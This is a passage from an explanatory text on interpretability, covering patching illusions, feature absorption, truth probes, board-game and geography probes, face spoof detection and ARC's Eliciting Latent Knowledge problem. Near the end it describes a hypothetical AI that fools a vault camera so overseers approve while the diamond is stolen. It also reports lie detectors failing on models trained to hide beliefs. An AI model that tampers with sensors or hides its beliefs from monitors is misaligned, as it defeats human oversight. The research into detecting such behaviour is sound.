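The researcher should therefore repeat the test with more of the layer's activity, such as several units or a set of directions. These might differ between the half-hidden cow and the cow mug even if the "cow" unit doesn't. But she can't keep adding activity indefinitely. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that if each layer depends only on the one before it and the two inputs line up position by position, patching every position in a layer changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole input. She would then just be running the model on the cow mug.

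### When later layers correct the error

A model can answer "mug" even when its "cow" unit has fired. As with the brain scans of people looking at cow mugs, later stages may have corrected an early stage's mistake, so an error in one component is not necessarily an error by the model.

Harding's *correct* intervention can help detect such an error. The researcher runs the model on the cow mug and lowers the unit's value from 6.6 to 1.0, which is its value for a plain mug. If the probability of "alive" falls from 8% to 1%, the unit had been pushing the model towards a wrong answer, although other evidence mostly outweighed it. When the probability is already very low, she should compare log odds, because a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% would barely change the model's accuracy.

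She should also ask the model to describe the mug. If the description goes from "a mug shaped like a cow" before the change to just "a mug" afterwards, the unit had been supplying correct information about the mug's appearance, and the change that improved the model's answer about animals made its description worse. Harding defines representation relative to a task, so on her account the unit could misrepresent the mug when the task is to identify animals but not when it is to describe shapes.

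Harding suggests using the *logit lens* to find where a correction happens. This method applies a language model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, as if the computation had ended there. If the reading is "cow" in the middle of the model and "mug" near the end, the layers in between changed the answer. The researcher could then ablate units that respond to handles. If the model now answers "cow", the handle was probably the reason for the correction.

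Even this wouldn't prove that the early unit was wrong. It might have correctly detected a cow-like appearance, which the later layers normally weigh against evidence such as a handle. Removing that evidence would produce the answer "cow" in either case. If the logit lens decoded "alive" as well as "cow" from a middle layer, that would be evidence of an early mistake, because being alive isn't part of how the mug looks.

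Later layers can also compensate for an ablated unit. Makelov and colleagues cite work on large language models in which ablating one component activated others that had been inactive and took over its role. So if ablating the "cow" unit has no effect, the model may still normally use it. Measuring the effect on the next few layers as well as the final answer, as Harding suggests, helps here too, since the first layers after the unit may change before the backup compensates.

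### When part of the activity does more than the whole

Patching can also produce false positives, particularly when an algorithm searches for the direction to patch. Makelov and colleagues show how a direction can appear to control an answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. The trick combines two directions at right angles to each other. The *disconnected* direction differs between the two inputs, but no later layer reads it. The *dormant* direction could change the answer, but has the same value for both inputs. The misleading direction lies halfway between them:

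*v* = (*v*_disconnected + *v*_dormant) / √2.

Suppose the disconnected direction has a value of 6 for a cow and 0 for a plain mug, while the dormant direction is 0 for both. Patching *v* from the cow into the run on the mug adds 3 to the mug's value on each direction. The change along the disconnected direction has no effect on the model's answer. But the dormant direction now has a value of 3, which neither photograph produces, and this makes the model answer "cow". The researcher concludes that *v* is where the model represents cows, but *v* combines a difference the model ignores with a pathway it wasn't using.

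Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a language model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to carry the positions of the names, in a layer that earlier analysis had found to contribute very little. The direction lay in the hidden activity of a multilayer perceptron, a part of the model that processes each word's activations separately. This activity affects the rest of the model only through one matrix, and changes along many directions have no effect on that matrix's output, so many directions are disconnected.

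In the same task, they also found a direction for the same information that passed further checks of how the model used it. That direction was in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. They argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion, and they don't conclude that researchers should stop patching directions.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge an alternative to the dormant-pathway interpretation, in which a component contains two sets of directions that both carry the information but whose effects normally cancel. They find it implausible that this would happen in as many layers as their results suggest. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation of the original case.

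Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They compare the effect of patching the chosen direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Let *Δ* be the difference between the source and base activations, and let *g* describe how sensitive the output is to small changes in each direction. If we split *Δ* into a part along the chosen direction and the rest, then approximately

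effect of the whole = *g · Δ* = *g · Δ*_part + *g · Δ*_rest.

So patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, patching the rest would move the dormant direction by −3, cancelling the +3 from the misleading direction. Patching the whole activation would therefore have no effect, which would alert the researcher to the problem.

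Patching only the part of an activation found by distributed alignment search often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. On CausalGym, a set of language tasks for comparing intervention methods, the search's median score was two to three times that of whole-activation patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced much of this excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the source input's answer. When they trained the search to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They confirmed this in fourteen models for patches made just before the output. Interchange-intervention accuracy can hide the excess, because pushing harder doesn't raise the score once a patch has changed the answer.

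For the "cow" unit, this comparison should use a live cow as the source. With a cow mug as the source, the effect of a part could easily exceed the effect of the whole without indicating a problem, because the "cow" unit would push the answer towards "cow" and the activity caused by the handle would push it back towards "mug".

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Another kind of false positive arises when the rule that translates activations into an algorithm's variables is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that if this rule can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm can match any network perfectly. In their experiments, interchange-intervention accuracy was nearly perfect even on untrained networks with random weights.

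The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Each layer then retains all the information in the input, so a sufficiently powerful rule can compute the variable even if the model doesn't. A rule as powerful as a good image classifier could extract "cow" from a layer that only detects edges. It could extract "cow-looking thing" from the same layer just as well, so we would learn little about the model from a perfect match for either label.

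Limiting the rule to linear functions, such as rotations, reduces this freedom. Sutter and colleagues recommend this limit when researchers have reason to believe the model stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they may have to weigh how well a rule fits against how complicated it is. Sutter and colleagues consider whether their result is just a form of overfitting, but point out that the rules they learned also worked on new test data.

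Geiger and colleagues accept the result but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm even when the match is very complicated, because researchers can still use the match to control the network. But they don't think every such claim explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances, and there is no reason to expect a contrived match to do so.

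They illustrate this with a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces. If she is using the general algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only within some narrower range. Some evidence suggests that the same approach works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, in which variables found with linear rules helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task where other methods could fail.

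Based on this reply, the researcher can limit her freedom when testing the "cow" unit by fitting the translation rule using only live cows and plain mugs. She can then fix the rule and use cow mugs and cows wrapped in blankets as sources. If she also fitted the rule to these decoys, it could score highly for whichever label she gave them.

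## Language-model features: the fact or the wording

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind. One of these autoencoders covers the output of the first of the model's 26 layers and has 65,536 units, one of which is related to dogs. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such units, lists labels for it written by several other language models. GPT-4o-mini labeled it "references to dogs", Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled it as the word "dog" in various contexts, and o4-mini labeled it as any token containing "dog".

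The choice between these labels resembles the one between "cow" and "cow look". A dog affects the model only through what people write about it, so the dog's sensory signature is text. The unit represents the animal under discussion on the worldly hypothesis, and the wording on the surface hypothesis. "Hot dog" is a decoy because it contains the usual word for the animal but refers to a sausage.

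### Inputs that separate the labels

In ordinary English the three labels predict almost the same responses, because most tokens containing "dog" are the word itself and most uses of the word refer to the animal. Neuronpedia reports that the unit fires on 0.043% of tokens, which would be about 1,350 of the 3.1 million tokens in the passages on its dashboard. A labelling model normally receives only a few of those with the strongest activations. To choose between the labels, a researcher has to write inputs for which they predict different responses.

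| Input | "References to dogs" | The word "dog" | Any token containing "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog slept" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "He ate a hot dog" | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| "Church dogma", with "dogma" as one token | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| "The poodle slept" | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| "Le chien dormait" (French for "the dog slept") | Fires | Silent | Silent |

She should first check how the model splits these words into tokens. Each token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so if "dogma" is split into "dog" and "ma", the activations at "dog" can't reflect the "ma". If the preceding words are also the same, no unit in any layer could distinguish that "dog" from the animal's name. "Dog-eared" has the same problem. "Hot dog" is a fairer test because "hot" comes before "dog".

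Some evidence already favors the wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash described contexts "ranging from hot dogs to animals", which suggests that the unit had fired on hot dogs in the examples Gemini was given. Neuronpedia also lists the ten tokens that the unit's direction would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output. All ten are forms of "dog" or "dogs", and none is "puppy" or "canine". This evidence is weaker because the calculation skips the 25 layers in between. But the model has done little to combine words with their context by this early point, so a label about the word is the better guess until somebody runs the inputs in the table.

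### When the dictionary is at fault

The unit may track references to dogs even if it doesn't activate on "poodle", because a separate "poodle" unit may activate instead, as a Holstein unit could in place of a "cow" unit. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this fault feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

The penalty that keeps the number of active units low causes it. Let *s* be a direction in the model's activations for "starts with S", and *w* a direction for whatever else is distinctive about the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation for "short" is

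*h* = *s* + *w*.

A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs both units at strength 1, for a standard penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with the combined entry (*s* + *w*)/√2 can produce exactly the same *h* with one unit at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favours the combined entry. The "starts with S" unit still fires for other words, but it must not fire for "short", or the reconstruction would contain *s* twice.

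Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's unit stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. The "starts with S" unit that misses "short" still looked like a good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81. The "short" unit was only about a fifth as closely aligned with a "starts with S" probe as that unit was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" unit reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other unit did. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, ablating it no longer had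 a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. It can also be partial. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes units that still fire weakly on the absorbed words while other units make up the difference. A low activation for "poodle" is therefore as ambiguous as no activation.

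To test whether absorption explains the missing response to "poodle", the researcher can train a probe to detect references to dogs in the same layer. If the probe recognises "poodle", she can look for units that fire on the word and check whether any of them point partly in the probe's direction. She can then ablate such a unit with and without that component, as Chanin and colleagues did, and see whether the model still treats a poodle as a dog. If no unit carries the information, the label "references to dogs" has failed a fair test. Absorption can explain only missing responses, so it would not account for a unit for the animal firing on "hot dog".

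### Training a probe for truth

A "dog" unit indicates at most what a passage is about. To find out what a model treats as true, researchers have looked for a feature that separates true statements from false ones. Chalmers distinguishes judgments active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. A probe reads activations, so it could find only the judgments.

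Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. About half were false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." They ran each statement through a language model, took the activations for its last word, and trained a small network on them to predict whether the statement was true. To check that the probe had not just learned about one topic, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth.

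In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b and added a seventh topic, capital cities. Accuracy was between 69% and 88% on most topics left out of the probe's training data. They then inserted a "not", turning statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy in three late layers, and each figure is from the best of ten probes.

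| Statements tested | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated company statements | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated company statements, after extra training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

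A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the original, which would be a little under 20% of the time. On negated facts, the probes scored between that figure and chance. The extra training helped only a little, even though it included the unnegated versions of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that accompanies truth in simple statements.

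Their deeper objection would apply even to a probe that handled negation. Training a probe requires correctly labelled statements, which limits the training set to uncontroversial ones. Uncontroversial truths are usually also commonly believed, asserted in textbooks and easy to look up online. A probe that detected any of these properties would score nearly as well as one that detected truth, just as a detector of cow-looking things would score nearly as well as a detector of cows.

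They add that a probe's output need not be the model's opinion, and appeal to Harding's criterion of use. An investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but he neither believes her forecasts nor acts on them.

### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, avoids the need for labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻. If *p* is the probe's output, between 0 and 1, training minimises the average over all pairs of

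(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term rules out assigning 0.5 to every statement.

But a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it also has a loss of zero, and if half the statements are true, it is right half the time. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups to hide the grammatical difference, and reported accuracies that often exceeded 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to their own sentences, the loss was very low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for those with one.

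Better rescaling might solve that problem, but consistency alone can't identify truth. For any property *P*, the probability that a statement is true and has *P*, plus the probability that it is false or lacks *P*, is 1. So a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be perfectly consistent.

### Is the fault in the probe, the layer or the model?

A probe might fail on negated statements because it learned the wrong direction, even though the activations contain the right one. To check this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered statements. With Llama 3.1 8B, a nonlinear probe trained and tested on negated statements did as well as one trained and tested on the originals. This suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's result reflected what the probes had learned more than what the activations contained.

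The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes in every layer of an instruction-following version of the same model, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it rates every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind but scored about 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both.

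We would expect a score near 0 from a probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in "Paris is not in France" too, so the probe rates this false statement highly. Surface content therefore seems to appear first, and something closer to truth in later layers. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had earlier described two directions, a general one that tracks truth whatever the grammar and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in layer 7, against 10% for the general one. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that the general direction explained more.

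The choice of layer can't fully explain the older failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tests models of increasing ability from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. Poulis and colleagues report that its probes transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to harder question sets.

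The best evidence against a simple wording explanation comes from arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues trained a layer-25 probe on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on the statements about cities. It scored 0.96 on average, although the two sets of inputs share almost no words. When they asked the model in the prompt whether each statement was correct, the score rose to 1.0.

The probes did much worse when checking a statement took several steps. One task was to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82 on it, but a probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Perhaps the model hadn't computed the answer by the end of the statement, so there was no judgment for the probes to detect. Poulis and colleagues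 tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, and didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers.

A feature that tracks a fact should respond in the same way however the fact is worded, but Haller and colleagues found that probes scored lower as the wording became less like ordinary text. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish, then trained and tested probes for ten models on the altered text. They measured how unusual the wording was by how low a probability the model assigned to it. On the original simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on the same scale that Poulis and colleagues used. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost accuracy fastest under the nonlinear probe.

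A bad enough typo can remove the information a reader needs, so some of this loss is weak evidence about the model. Translation is more informative because it sharply reduced the probe's score while hardly changing the probability the model assigned to the text. Mistakes by the translation software may account for part of the drop. Gaps in the model's knowledge are a less likely explanation, because scores fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

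### True, or only familiar

None of these experiments fully separates "true" from "commonly asserted". Even a probe that transfers from arithmetic to cities might be detecting improbable text rather than falsehood, because a model trained on ordinary text would assign low probability to the endings of both "37 + 15 = 53" and "The city of Paris is in Japan".

Familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths would distinguish between the labels. "People use only ten per cent of their brains" is false but familiar. If the probe rates it highly, that favours "commonly asserted", unless the model itself gets the fact wrong. A probe that correctly read the model's judgments would then rate it highly too, so a researcher should choose misconceptions that the model corrects when asked. TruthfulQA, one of the datasets Haller and colleagues used, asks questions based on common misconceptions. The nonlinear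 probe scored at least 0.75 on it before any rewording, which counts against the simplest version of the familiarity hypothesis. But they had trained the probe on the same dataset, so it may have picked up other cues, such as how cautious the correct answers sound.

Long sums are a source of true statements that a model is unlikely to have seen. There are fewer than 40,000 ways to combine two whole numbers below 100 with one of the four basic operations, and a large training set could contain many of them. With four numbers and three operations there are billions, so most have probably never appeared in print, though anyone with a calculator can check them. Probes transfer poorly to these sums, which casts some doubt on the label "true". Poulis and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to difficulty, and they may well be right, but longer sums are also less familiar. A better test would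 use sums that are rare in print but that the model solves reliably.

A model may also have more than one truth feature. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports finding both directions that work across many kinds of truth and directions that work for only one. Probes trained on one kind often failed on another, but a probe trained on all of them together performed well. A suitable measure of how closely two probes' directions align almost perfectly predicted how well one would work in the other's domain. When the researchers intervened, the specialised directions changed the model's behaviour more effectively than the general ones. Finding a general direction counts against the view that probes only pick up local cues, but the model may not mainly rely on that direction.

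Detecting lies is a harder test of whether a probe reads what a model believes, because a lying model's words differ from its beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he verified by reading the models' written reasoning. On these models, the two detectors that used activations and the one that used output probabilities all did much worse. The fourth, a judge that read the written reasoning, remained strong, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

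A detector could succeed on prompted lies by picking up traces of the instruction to lie, a surface feature of the prompt. That would explain the drop, although the special training might also have changed how the models represent belief. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### A board the model never sees

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether language models track the truth is an empirical question, because tracking it may be a good way to predict words. They are replying to critics, who often argue that a system trained to predict the next word has no use for facts. Board games are convenient for testing this because the facts are simple and a researcher can compute them exactly.

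In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on such records and used nonlinear probes to recover the state of the board from the model's activations. Chanin and colleagues report that Neel Nanda later found linear representations of the board and could edit them as well as read them.

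The surface explanation is that the model predicts moves from patterns in the record, such as which squares usually follow one another, and the probe computes the board position. A nonlinear probe might do this, since the activations must contain a lot of information about the moves. A linear probe is much less able to, so Nanda's finding makes the explanation less plausible.

Editing the model's internal activity allows a more direct test. After Black opens at d3, White can legally play c3, c5 or e3. Suppose a researcher edits only the activity that represents square e4, so that it represents a white disc instead of a black one. On the edited board, e3 is no longer legal, but c2, c4 and c6 become legal. If the model uses the represented board, its predictions should change to match. If it relies on the record of moves, it should still predict c3, c5 or e3, because the record hasn't changed.

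Different move orders can also lead to the same position. The opening d3, c3, c4 produces the same board as c4, c3, d3, so a feature for the colour of a square should respond the same way after both, while a feature for the last move should respond differently.

Even a model that passed both tests would have learned about the board only through the record. If a scorekeeper wrote down the wrong square, the model would represent the position implied by the record, not the one on the table. Whether that counts as an error about the real board depends on what we take the feature's function to be, as it did with the cow-shaped mug. The edit is good evidence that the model uses something more abstract than the wording, but it can't show that the feature represents the discs themselves.

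### Places on a map

The same question arises for models trained on ordinary text. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's activations for their names. The model may represent where places are, or only which names appear together. A probe could estimate coordinates from textual cues, because writers tend to mention neighbouring towns in the same passage and the spelling of a name often reveals the language of the region.

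To separate the readings, a researcher needs places whose distance apart doesn't match how often their names appear together. London and New York are far apart but often appear in the same sentence, whereas villages on either side of a closed border are close together but rarely do. "Paris" is also a useful test in a story set in Texas, which has a town of that name. If the predicted position moves to Texas when an earlier sentence mentions Dallas, the feature isn't tracking the name alone, though it could still be tracking the words that appear near it.

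She could also intervene on the model, using the probe's directions to shift its activity for a town by the equivalent of several hundred kilometres east, and then ask it which way to travel from that town to a second one and what time the sun rises there. If the answers change consistently with the shift, the model uses the coordinates as a position. If only the names of neighbouring towns change, a representation of associated words would explain the result equally well.

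Goldstein and Levinstein argue against a general form of this surface explanation, in which memorisation and shallow shortcuts account for everything a language model does. Researchers still have to rule out the shortcut for each feature separately, because a model could represent an Othello board and still handle geography by association.

### Do models converge on one reality?

Comparing models seems to offer an alternative to these separate tests. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues observed that as models become larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even between models of different designs and between text and image models. Their explanation, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that there is only one reality to model and any sufficiently capable system approaches it. If that is right, features shared by very different models are probably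 about the world, because the wording of a sentence and the pixels of a photograph have little in common.

The measurement compares similarities between inputs, so it doesn't require matching one model's neurons to another's. For a model with activations *f*(*x*), a researcher can compute

*K*(*i*, *j*) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ⱼ)

for every pair of inputs, and compare the resulting table with the one for a second model. The two models are aligned if pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other.

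Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this alignment comes from the chance correlations that their proof predicts for large models. Landau and Keren report that many of the alignment effects disappeared after correction for these correlations. Some more modest, local similarities remained. Gröger and colleagues call their alternative an Aristotelian view, in which models may come to share structure that is useful for their tasks but need not approach a single complete picture of the world.

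Landau and Keren's own objection would apply even if all the alignment survived. Similarity between models is a pattern of correlations, and correlations don't determine content, for the same reason that the disjunction problem arises. They accept a weaker version of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever produced their data. They think that to go further, researchers would have to identify which internal states carry content and what later parts of the system use them for.

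The collection of 1,000 photographs with one cow-shaped mug shows how little alignment can contribute. Suppose one model tracks cows, another tracks only their appearance, and they treat every photograph alike except the mug. Each model's table of similarities has a million entries, and the two tables can differ only in the mug's row and column, about 0.2% of the total. The models would be almost perfectly aligned even though they represent different things.

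## When the instruments themselves are faked

When a decoy is a cow-shaped mug, a working camera still produces an accurate photograph of a mug. Other decoys work by giving an instrument false evidence. If a security camera transmits yesterday's recording of a room, a model that relies on the camera may receive exactly what it would have received from an undisturbed room. Face recognition engineers have dealt with milder versions of this problem for years.

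### Photographs in place of faces

A phone with face unlock compares a camera image with a stored record of its owner's face. A printed photograph of the owner may match the record just as well, so separate software checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, a check the industry calls presentation attack detection.

The checks rely on differences between faces and pictures of faces. A sensor that measures the distance to many points can distinguish a face from a sheet of paper, because the paper is flat and a nose is closer to the camera than the ears. A printed face also moves together with its printed background, unlike a live head. Skin, paper and silicone reflect infrared light differently. *UniAttackData Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes an early collection of 400 videos, half genuine attempts and half printed photographs, which came with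 a sample program for analysing motion.

Two error rates describe how well such software works. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs it accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces it rejects:

APCER = spoofs accepted / spoofs presented

BPCER = live faces rejected / live faces presented

The software gives each face a score and accepts the face as live if the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER, so neither rate means much without the other. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 attempts are spoofs, APCER is 10% and BPCER is 1%. On average, the software accepts one spoof and rejects nine, but it also rejects about 100 live people. More than 90% of its rejections are mistakes, even though both error rates look fairly low.

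*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the first large test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covered 82 algorithms that need no special sensors or action from the user. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*, one company's algorithm had an APCER near zero for printed photographs and for videos replayed on a screen. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms kept BPCER below 5% in the mask test, and treats anything above that as too high for practical use.

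More recent claims are stronger but come from companies. In December 2025, FaceTec announced that a testing laboratory had found an APCER of 0% for its software in every category (Biometric Update, *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*). The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. If the software rejected 300 out of 300 independent spoofs, its true APCER for spoofs of that kind could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The tests also covered injection attacks, in which false images reach the software without passing through the camera. Checking the face for depth or reflection may not detect these attacks, so the software also needs evidence that the images came from the device's own camera.

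Each new kind of evidence exposes some decoys and leaves a smaller class of better ones. A depth sensor exposes a flat photograph but not a mask of the right shape, and an infrared camera may expose the mask by its material. If *D*ᵢ is the set of decoys that pass check *i*, the decoys that pass all *k* checks are

*D*₁ ∩ *D*₂ ∩ … ∩ *D*ₖ.

Adding a check can shrink the set of decoys that pass every check, but never enlarge it. How much the set shrinks depends on whether the checks miss the same decoys. If depth and infrared checks each miss 10% of masks independently, only 1% pass both, but if they miss the same masks, 10% still pass. The system can't distinguish the decoys that remain from the real thing.

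The same reasoning applies to a feature labelled "live face". Software trained only on live people, paper and screens may have learned to detect signs of paper and screens and to treat anything without them as live. A researcher can test this with a kind of spoof that was not in the training data, such as masks. If APCER, the share of spoofs accepted as live, is 1% for photographs and 40% for masks, "no sign of paper or a screen" is a better label than "live face".

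### The diamond in the vault

In a spoof test, the testers know which faces are real because they presented the spoofs themselves. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a situation where the people in charge may not know what is real.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the system carried them out. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos people would approve. Some actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow, so the search could choose actions that let a thief take the diamond while the camera goes on showing it.

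Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor's internal activity would reflect the tampering, because it couldn't otherwise have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the real room. Its internal state might therefore distinguish "the diamond is there" from "the camera shows the diamond", even though it outputs only video. They call the problem of getting this information out of the model "eliciting latent knowledge".

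The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label scenarios they understand and train the reporter on these labels, hoping it will also answer correctly in scenarios nobody understands.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human viewer each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. Training could produce either of two reporters:

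- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the point where the predictor locates the diamond and reports whether that point is in the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, works out what a human would conclude from them, and reports that.

The direct translator can still be wrong if the predictor is wrong about the diamond. But it reports the predictor's best estimate of the world, while the human simulator reports an estimate of someone's opinion.

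Labels from human viewers can't favour the direct translator. Let *h*(*x*) be the human's label for scenario *x* and *r*(*x*) the reporter's answer. Training reduces the error

*P*(*r*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)).

A perfect human simulator reproduces people's labels exactly, so its error is zero. Suppose people label 10,000 scenarios and tampering fools them in 50. A perfectly accurate direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, so its error is 0.5%, and training penalises it for those correct answers. If someone could remove the 50 mistakes, both reporters would have zero error and training would favour neither.

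Examples of tampering that people can easily spot don't solve the problem, because they only rule out a cruder reporter.

| Scenario | Diamond is there | Camera shows it | Human concludes it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| Obvious tampering | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden tampering | No | Yes | Yes |

A reporter that tracked only what the camera shows would misjudge cases of obvious tampering. The direct translator and the human simulator differ only in the last row, where the human's label is wrong.

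*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal condition under which cases that people understand would be enough, which is that the cases vary sufficiently in the strengths of the model's features. To see why, suppose *d* is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if not, *c* is 1 if a human would conclude that it is there and 0 if not, and a linear reporter outputs *ad* + *bc*. In the first three rows of the table *d* equals *c*, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit the labels. These include (1, 0), the direct translator, and (0, 1), the human simulator. In a case of hidden tampering, *d* = 0 and *c* = 1, so the reporter outputs *b*. The correct label is 0, so *b* must be 0 and *a* must be 1, which leaves only the direct translator. But that label would have to come from somebody who knew more than the viewer.

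Christiano and colleagues also consider adding more cameras. They think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might fool all the cameras, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

Other proposals are meant to make training favor the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible given the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary widely but contain no extra information about the diamond.

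The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that doesn't require finding a "diamond" feature. Researchers would use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why predicted videos show the diamond, then check whether the same reason applies to a new case. This assumes that normal and abnormal reasons look different inside the model. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that this may not always be true.

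### A benchmark for tampering

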